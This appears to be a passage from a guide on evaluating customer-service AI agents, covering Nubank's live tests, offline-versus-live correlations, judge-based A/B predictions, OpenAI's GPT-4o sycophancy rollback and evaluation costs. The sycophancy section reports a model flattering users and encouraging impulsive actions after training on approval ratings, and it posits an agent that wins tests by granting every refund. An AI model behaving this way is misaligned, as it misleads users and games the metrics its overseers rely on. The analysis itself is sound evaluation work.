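Gupta and colleagues report live results for five of Nubank's agents. For the card-delivery agent, they compared ten new variants with a baseline, starting each at 1% of traffic and increasing its share. (Elsewhere they say eleven, apparently counting the baseline.) Successive variants added a written procedure, tools for tracking deliveries, detection of frustrated customers and the ability to reissue a card.

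The satisfaction measure is a transactional net promoter score. Customers answer a survey after the conversation, and the score is the percentage of enthusiastic answers minus the percentage of negative ones. The score would rise by 37 points if 18.5% of respondents moved from negative to enthusiastic, so a 37-point gain does not mean 37% more customers were satisfied. The self-service rate is the share of requests resolved without staff.

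| Agent | Satisfaction gain | Self-service gain | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute the one fall in self-service to temporary failures in requests to the model. They give no margins of error for any of these gains, though a 37-point rise in a large live test is unlikely to be due to chance. The card-delivery baseline could only search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to a person, so much of that rise probably comes from giving the agent more tools. The result shows that the finished agent was far better than a very limited one, but it is little evidence of how much any single change to the prompt helped.

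Satisfaction can also rise because the agent talks to fewer difficult customers. Suppose the shop's agent handles 800 easy conversations, in which 90% of customers are satisfied, and 200 hard ones, in which 40% are. Overall satisfaction is 80%. If the agent passes 150 of the hard cases to staff, its own satisfaction score rises to 87%, though its answers are no better. Gupta and colleagues point out this trade-off. Such transfers can't be the main explanation at Nubank, because self-service rose for four of the five agents, but detecting and transferring frustrated customers could account for part of the card-delivery gain.

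The shop can avoid this problem by counting every customer under the version they were randomly assigned, including those who ended up with a member of staff. The same issue affects the last column of the table, because Nubank measures satisfaction separately for the agent and for human experts, who receive the cases the agent couldn't handle. If the cases were equally hard, the agents might be further behind than the figures suggest.

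### Whether offline scores predict live results

Gupta and colleagues also compared the card-delivery variants' offline scores with their live results, and describe the correlation as strong. The two variants with the largest offline improvements, whose failure rates fell by about 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gains in satisfaction. A variant with almost no offline improvement had almost no gain in satisfaction. They conclude that offline evaluation reliably predicts results in production.

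Ten variants of one agent don't justify that much confidence. With ten independent points, even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. The points also aren't independent, because later variants built on earlier ones. Both scores would tend to rise as the team added tools and fixed faults, and any two rising series correlate. A harder test would be to tell two neighbouring variants apart using the offline scores.

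The comparison also omits the variants that Nubank excluded because its offline judges rated them unpromising, so nobody knows how customers would have responded to them. If the judges wrongly rejected a good variant, the comparison would not show it. Such screening often weakens a correlation by narrowing the range of scores, so it doesn't show that Nubank's result is spurious. But Nubank uses the scores mainly to reject variants, and the comparison leaves that use largely untested. The shop could check its own judges by sending 1% of traffic to a few low-scoring but harmless versions.

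Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that the size of an offline gain is a poor guide to how much satisfaction will improve. Satisfaction with the debt-management agent rose by 40 points when offline failures fell by only 3.5 points. For the credit-limit agent, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, and satisfaction rose by 4.5 points. The agents have different judges and baselines, so this doesn't contradict the card-delivery result, but a team can't use the ratio of satisfaction gain to offline gain from one agent to predict the results for another.

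At Copilot, the link was much weaker. Gong and colleagues compared scores on five offline benchmarks with live results for 20 candidates in two phases of development, and none of the correlations was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the most promising benchmark, a model judge predicted which suggestions users would accept or reject. Better scores were associated with fewer dismissals, with a rank correlation of −0.71 in the first phase and −0.45 in the second, but the interval for the second runs from −0.92 to +0.34.

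On another benchmark, candidates with higher scores had more dismissed suggestions, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.60. This is probably because the benchmark gives higher scores to models that make more suggestions, and users accept some of the extra ones and dismiss others. With about ten candidates per phase, a real relationship could easily go undetected, so these results don't show that offline tests are useless. The Copilot team still uses these tests to discard candidates with known faults before a live test.

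### Predicting experiments with judges that may abstain

Because live tests are slow, several groups have tried to predict their results. The most extensive test comes from Meta, where Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, predicted whether a new version of an assistant would raise or lower engagement. Their system uses a language model trained on past conversations to estimate, from each version's answers to 4,832 fixed cases, how likely a user is to return within six hours. A formula fitted to earlier experiments converts the difference between the versions' estimates into a prediction. The system abstains if the interval around the prediction includes zero.

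Li and colleagues then held the formula fixed and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The system predicted a change in 75 of them. In 58, the experiment found a significant change in the same direction, and in the other 17 it found no clear change. The system never predicted the wrong direction, whereas the return estimate without the formula did 31 times. The experiments found 68 significant changes, and the system's F1 score was 81.1%.

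Most of the improvement came from easy cases. In 35 comparisons, the two versions used models from different capability tiers, and the formula includes which one is from the higher tier. The system got 33 of these right and abstained on the other two. The 78 comparisons within a tier were harder, and a shop that is rewording its prompt has this kind of case. The system predicted 42 changes among them and was right about 25, for an F1 score of 66.7%. The simple return estimate scored 63.0%, and the difference could be due to chance.

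Li and colleagues made every prediction before the experiment but chose how to analyse the results afterwards. Their data also covers only versions that reached an experiment. Meta uses the predictions to decide which versions to test first and still requires an experiment before a launch. Another company would need its own target. Meta counts a user's return within six hours as a success, but a customer who writes to the shop again that soon probably still has an unsolved problem.

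Judges without such calibration do much worse. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) showed Gemini 3 Flash screenshots of two versions of a web page and had it predict which had won a real A/B test. Over 330 tests, its kappa with the real results was 0.14, barely better than chance. About 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a significant result, but agreement was no higher on the reliable half, where kappa was 0.11 with an interval that included zero.

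The judge voted up to 20 times on each test. When Dooskin accepted only verdicts with a clear majority, the judge gave an answer for 49% of the tests, and its kappa on the reliable results rose to 0.31. But that threshold was one of four he had tried. A stricter rule, which required unanimous votes, failed on new data. Of the judge's 33 unanimous predictions, 76% were right, while always choosing the new page would have been right 94% of the time. The judge did no better than chance even though its verdicts matched those of an earlier run in all 31 cases that the two runs shared.

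Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B tests did no better. They judged 50 pairs of pages and were right 48.5% of the time, although they agreed with one another fairly well. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such predictions, so the negative results are more credible than the positive one. Web pages are also very different from support conversations.

Simulated customers might instead reduce the number of real customers a test needs. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) combines simulated results with a real experiment to narrow the margin of error, and the benefit depends on how well the simulations track real behaviour. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when simulations could replace people entirely. The simulated results must capture every way in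 which the change affects people, and their relationship to human results must be the same in the new test as in the calibration data, but they don't have to match human results exactly. The overly forthcoming simulators in offline tests would often fail the first condition.

### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

Offline tests and live experiments can also agree and both be wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

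A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

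The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The problem with OpenAI's A/B tests of its GPT-4o update was what they measured, not random assignment, since the users in the test may well have preferred the new model. The tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had also added a training reward based on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's admission that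 it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The reward was one of several changes in the update. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

A support agent could go wrong in the same way. If the shop's main metric is satisfaction, a version that grants every refund request will win the A/B test. The shop needs a guardrail metric for refunds that break the policy, and test cases in which a friendly, insistent customer is not entitled to a refund.

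OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to give more weight to expert testers. The last promise is compatible with the experience of Dooskin's practitioners because the tasks differed. The practitioners were guessing which page customers would prefer, which an experiment can determine better than any expert, whereas OpenAI's testers had noticed a change in behaviour that no metric covered. A company can act on such a warning by delaying the release until someone has built a test for the change.

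## What evaluation costs, and when it outweighs the agent

Teams have to build, run and maintain all these tests, judges and experiments, and the resulting evaluation system can be more complex than the agent or cost more to run. Lior Gavish, a founder of Monte Carlo, argues in OODA Loop's *AI agent evaluations* that a model judge can cost more than the agent it grades. Monte Carlo sells software for monitoring agents, so his view needs checking against other figures.

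### A small agent in a large system

The complexity argument is older than language-model agents. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) applied the idea of technical debt, the extra work that earlier shortcuts cause later, to machine learning. They argued that the model is a small part of a working system and that the software around it is expensive to maintain. They suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of ready-made packages. The percentages are a rough illustration and don't describe evaluation code in particular.

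leehanchung extended the argument to agent evaluation in June 2026. To evaluate a chatbot's single answers, a team needs little more than a spreadsheet with columns for the prompt, response, label and score. An agent changes databases and files, so its evaluators also need software that sets up those databases, runs the agent, records every change and restores the starting state. leehanchung calls this the data plane. The control plane is the software that chooses what to run and decides whether the result should affect a release.

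The shop's evaluation system has more parts than its agent. The agent is a rented model with written instructions, four tools and a refund limit. The evaluation system has a test database, tasks with reference solutions, a simulated customer, code checks, judges, a golden set, a trace store with a privacy filter, alerts, and software that assigns customers to experiments. leehanchung doesn't say how much code is involved. A company can buy or borrow much of an evaluation system, but may still have to build some of it. Criteo started with small separate pipelines and then adopted Langfuse, an open-source platform, but still had to write its own library of shared metrics and software to record traces from its C# programs.

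The parts also depend on one another, a problem that Sculley and colleagues call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, it has to update the agent's instructions, the expected outcomes of some tasks, several rubrics and part of the golden set. Even if the shop switches to a better judge, it has to measure the judge's error rates again.

### Snapshots, replay and branching

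Suppose the agent picks the wrong one of two orders at step 16 of a 20-step conversation. If engineers rerun the conversation from step 1, the model may take different steps and never reach the same situation. leehanchung therefore recommends checkpoints, which are snapshots that engineers can restore. Besides a copy of the database, a checkpoint must include the conversation so far, the agent's notes, the tool results, the versions of the model and harness, the clock and any unfinished jobs.

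Engineers can resume the interrupted run from a checkpoint, or replay a known run to see what happened. They can also branch, starting from the checkpoint with one thing changed, such as the model. Each branch needs its own fresh copy of the database, just as each trial of a test task does. If the old model picks the right order in 8 of 20 branches and the new one in 19 of 20, the new model is probably better at this decision. The branches don't show how often customers' conversations reach that point, so they can't replace the full suite.

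Branching cuts the cost of a run by a smaller percentage than it cuts the number of steps, because the model rereads the conversation at every step and later steps therefore cost more. If the text grows by the same amount each time, the last five of 20 steps use 43% of the tokens that the model reads. A branch that skips the first 15 steps, or 75% of the run's steps, therefore saves 57% of those tokens.

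Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, first tried to test its incident-investigation agent by rerunning live investigations, but the systems changed between runs and the data the agent needed expired. Datadog then built a set of labelled cases and a platform that replays realistic investigations offline. It worked with hundreds of its own teams to collect and label real incidents.

### Versions, release gates and shortcuts

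To reproduce a judge's score, engineers need the judge's model, its prompt and the rules that combine its verdicts. Criteo keeps numbered versions of its judge prompts in Langfuse. Recording the model's name, however, may not be enough to identify the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some suppliers replace a model without notice and keep the same name. Some resellers also serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name. The shop therefore has to regrade old traces even when its records show no change.

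A release gate is a rule that uses test results to allow or block a release. *5 Agent CI/CD Evaluation Best Practices* (Gavish, 2025) lists soft failures, automatic retries and localised triggers among the lessons from Monte Carlo's own agents. A soft failure is usually a warning that doesn't block the release, and a localised trigger runs only the tests related to a change.

These measures save time but can hide faults. Suppose a change cuts the agent's success rate on one task from 99% to 70%. If the gate allows two retries and accepts any pass, the faulty version gets through about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). The gate should count all three attempts. Localised triggers are useful while engineers are working on a change, but a new refund instruction can also affect exchanges, so the shop should run the full suite before release.

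leehanchung describes how small shortcuts add up. A team keeps its tasks in one file and its judge prompts in a shared spreadsheet, uses whatever model the supplier offers by default, and posts failures as screenshots. After a model upgrade, the average score rises but customers complain. Nobody can reproduce the complaints, because the live agent had different memory, instructions and time limits from the tested one. The team adds some tasks, the average rises again, and the fault is still there.

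Careful evaluators have these problems too. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard results they had paid for after discovering that a customer-service agent's prompt contained examples from the test. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. Anthropic reports that the grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…, and that some tasks were unclear or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

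### A month's bill

Suppose the shop runs 200 test tasks five times each for each of 20 releases a month, or 20,000 test runs in total. It handles 10,000 live conversations a week, about 43,000 a month, so testing would add about 46% to that traffic. The same number of test runs would be twice the live traffic of an agent with 10,000 conversations a month, but only 2% of the traffic of one with a million.

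Each run also needs grading. If the trace grows to 30,000 tokens over 20 steps, the agent reads about 15,000 tokens per step on average, or 300,000 in total. Ten judges that each read the finished trace once also read 300,000 tokens, so together they can cost as much as the agent.

Assume that both models charge $1 per million tokens read. An agent run then costs $0.30, and so does grading it with ten judges. This calculation leaves out the simulated customer and the text that the models write, which costs more per token but is much shorter. Actual prices vary widely. In September 2025, according to Kapoor and colleagues, a million tokens read cost $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $15 with Claude Opus 4.1.

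People also read 200 traces a week. At ten minutes each, this takes 33 hours, close to a full-time job. At $40 an hour, it costs about $5,800 a month.

| Monthly cost | 10,000 conversations | 43,000 (the shop) | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live agent | $3,000 | $12,900 | $300,000 |
| Agent in test runs | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Judges on test runs | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Judges on all live conversations | $3,000 | $12,900 | $300,000 |
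| People reading traces | $5,800 | $5,800 | $5,800 |
| Total evaluation | $20,800 | $30,700 | $317,800 |

Evaluation costs about seven times as much as the live agent at the smallest volume and 2.4 times as much for the shop. At a million conversations, the two cost nearly the same, and judging every conversation accounts for almost all of the evaluation cost.

### Caching, sampling and smaller judges

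Few companies would pay all of these costs in full. Many suppliers cache text that a model has recently processed and charge less when it is reused. The agent's prompt at each step begins with the text from the step before, so with a 90% discount, the company would pay full price for 30,000 tokens and a tenth of the price for the other 270,000. The agent's cost per run would fall from $0.30 to $0.057.

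The judges get the same saving only if their prompts put the trace first and the criterion last, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did. If each prompt starts with a different criterion, every judge call is billed at full price, and the judges cost more than five times as much as the agent. Judges that start at the same time may also miss the discount, because no earlier call has finished processing the trace.

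Elastic's *Why your AI bill tripled while token prices fell 75%* cites an audit of 30 engineering teams in which repeated text accounted for 62% of the bill for running models. Elastic is a vendor, so the figure is only a reason for the shop to check its own bills.

The shop can also judge a random 10% of live conversations. Langfuse (2026) shows users the past week's volume and the estimated cost before they turn on a judge, which helps them choose a share. With 1,000 judged conversations a week instead of 10,000, the standard error of the flagged share rises from 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, and rare failures become harder to find. Checks written in code cost almost nothing, so the shop can still run them on every conversation.

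A smaller judge could reduce the bill further. LangChain trained an open model to detect conversations in which the user thought the agent had made an error. One version was 96.1% and 90.8% accurate on two sets of conversations, compared with 98.9% and 89.1% for GPT-5.5. LangChain sells a judge for the same task, and Broekhuizen, Karkhanis and Trivedy (2026), in *Introducing LangSmith Tuned Evaluators, starting with Perceived Error*, promise top accuracy "at a fraction of the cost". The shop would need to measure such a judge's sensitivity and specificity before relying on it.

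The next table shows the evaluation bill divided by the live agent's bill as the shop adds each saving in turn. The last row assumes that judges cost a tenth as much.

| Savings so far | 10,000 conversations | 43,000 (the shop) | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Caching for agent and judges | 15.1 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Judging 10% of live conversations | 14.2 | 3.4 | 0.24 |
| Smaller judges | 12.3 | 2.9 | 0.13 |

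Together, these savings cut the shop's evaluation bill from $30,700 to about $7,100 a month. The ratio of evaluation cost to agent cost still rises from 2.4 to 2.9, because caching makes the agent much cheaper while the people reading traces cost the same. Their work now accounts for over 80% of the evaluation bill. For a small agent, cheaper models make evaluation more likely to cost more than the agent.

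### Published costs

Published figures suggest that $0.30 per run is reasonable for customer service. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks. Each run averaged $1.84 and 115,000 tokens. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports lower costs for airline customer-service tasks on the same leaderboard, with a median of $0.44 per task and a range from $0.01 to $3.61. At that median, the shop's 20,000 test runs would cost $8,800.

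The choice of harness can affect the cost of an evaluation more than the choice of benchmark. On one set of web tasks, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to test one combination of model and harness and $1,577 to test another, although the two combinations differed in accuracy by only two percentage points. A company that deployed the expensive combination would pay more for both testing and live use, so the ratio of testing costs to live costs would not change much.

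Gavish is right that a judge can cost more than the agent, at least when the rubric is long and the judge is expensive. The clearest example is PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce research papers. Its rubrics contain 8,316 criteria for 20 papers. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running an agent with the model o1 cost about $400 per paper. Grading one paper cost $66 with a small judge, but would have cost about $830 with o1 as the judge. A cheaper version of PaperBench cut grading to $10 per paper by leaving out the step that runs the agent's code, so it also tests less.

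Repeating runs raises the cost of an evaluation proportionally. Kapoor and colleagues mostly ran each configuration once. Hugging Face estimates that running each one eight times would have raised the cost from $40,000 to $320,000. The shop also has to choose how many trials to run, on a smaller scale. In the earlier example of a suite with easy and harder tasks, running five trials per task instead of one roughly halved the standard error but cost five times as much. One trial per task may be enough for small changes, and the shop can run all five for major releases.

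Ndzomga proposes saving money by testing only on tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents passed. This reduced the number of tasks by 44–70% and mostly preserved the ranking of agents. In the hardest setting, with an unfamiliar harness, the best selection method still ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly. Ndzomga excluded one benchmark from the main results because only four of its tasks were in the 30–70% range. Filtering tasks this way is less suitable for the shop's release tests because it would discard most of the regression suite, which consists of tasks that the agent nearly always passes. Two successive versions of the agent are also likely to be among the close pairs that a reduced suite ranks wrongly.

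Limiting how long the agent may work also saves money, but it can change the result. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising such limits changed how capable agents appeared. If the agent may take 40 steps in production but the test stops it at 20, its score will be too low on tasks that need more than 20 steps.

These bills leave out most of the work. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it, and that building this software was a large engineering project. hamel.dev's *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* estimates that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on the guide's own projects. According to the guide, most of that time should go into understanding failures rather than building automated checks.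 This is one consultancy's experience, and reading failures is also how engineers learn what to fix, so other teams would count some of that time as ordinary development.

### The case for a small system

A new agent may not need much formal evaluation. Anthropic says teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing, their own use of the product and intuition. For Claude Code, it relied at first on feedback from employees and outside users, then added tests for narrow qualities such as short answers and correct file edits, and later for broader problems such as overcomplicated code. The company behind Bolt, an app-building agent, started its evaluation system only after the product was widely used, and built it in three months.

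The 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic recommends are enough while changes to the agent still have large effects. Criteo began with simple checks, such as whether the agent called the expected tool, and used model judges only where those checks didn't work. Some companies with live agents still do without automated evaluation. One of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, for example, adjusts its agent by hand for each client in response to feedback.

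The shop could start with 50 tasks, three trials of each and one release a week. With caching, these 600 monthly runs would cost about $34. If code grades the runs and someone spends five hours a week reading 30 live traces, the reading costs about $870 a month. The total is about $900, or 37% of the live agent's $2,450 bill. The suite's score would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the shop would catch a badly broken release but miss a two-point decline.

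Anthropic also warns against waiting too long to build tests. Manual checks are no longer enough when users say the agent has got worse and the team can't tell whether they are right. A company without tests may need weeks to assess a new model, while one with a good test suite can upgrade in days. The shop can learn from its past failures, so it should save those cases from the start, even if it doesn't automate them until later.

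### When evaluation costs more

Some evaluation costs are nearly fixed, such as test runs and reviewers' pay, while the cost of judging live traffic grows with the number of conversations. As long as judging costs less per conversation than the agent does, there is a volume at which the two bills are equal:

monthly conversations = fixed evaluation cost / (agent's cost per conversation − average judging cost per conversation).

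With all the savings in the table, the shop's fixed cost is about $7,030 a month. The agent costs $0.057 per conversation, and judging costs an average of $0.0006 across all conversations, including those that aren't judged. Evaluation therefore costs more than the agent below about 125,000 conversations a month. Adding $5,000 a month for half of an engineer's time raises the break-even point to about 213,000. With the small system, the break-even point is about 16,000.

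If a company judges every conversation and the judges together cost at least as much as the agent, evaluation costs more than the agent at any volume. This can happen with ten judges at the agent's price or with a single judge that has a very long rubric.

Evaluation can be worth the money even when it costs more than the agent. Paying staff to handle the shop's 43,000 monthly conversations, at ten minutes each, would cost about $287,000. Even before any reductions, the evaluation bill of $30,700 is about a tenth of that. The agent's bill is a poor guide to how much the shop should spend on evaluation because it leaves out the cost of mistakes, such as a wrong refund, which costs the shop the same whether the model call behind it cost three cents or thirty.

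The complexity of an evaluation depends less on traffic than on what the agent can do. Testing an agent that issues refunds requires a database that engineers can restore, whether the agent serves a hundred customers or a million. An agent that only answers questions about opening hours changes nothing when it runs, so a spreadsheet of questions and correct answers may be enough to test it.
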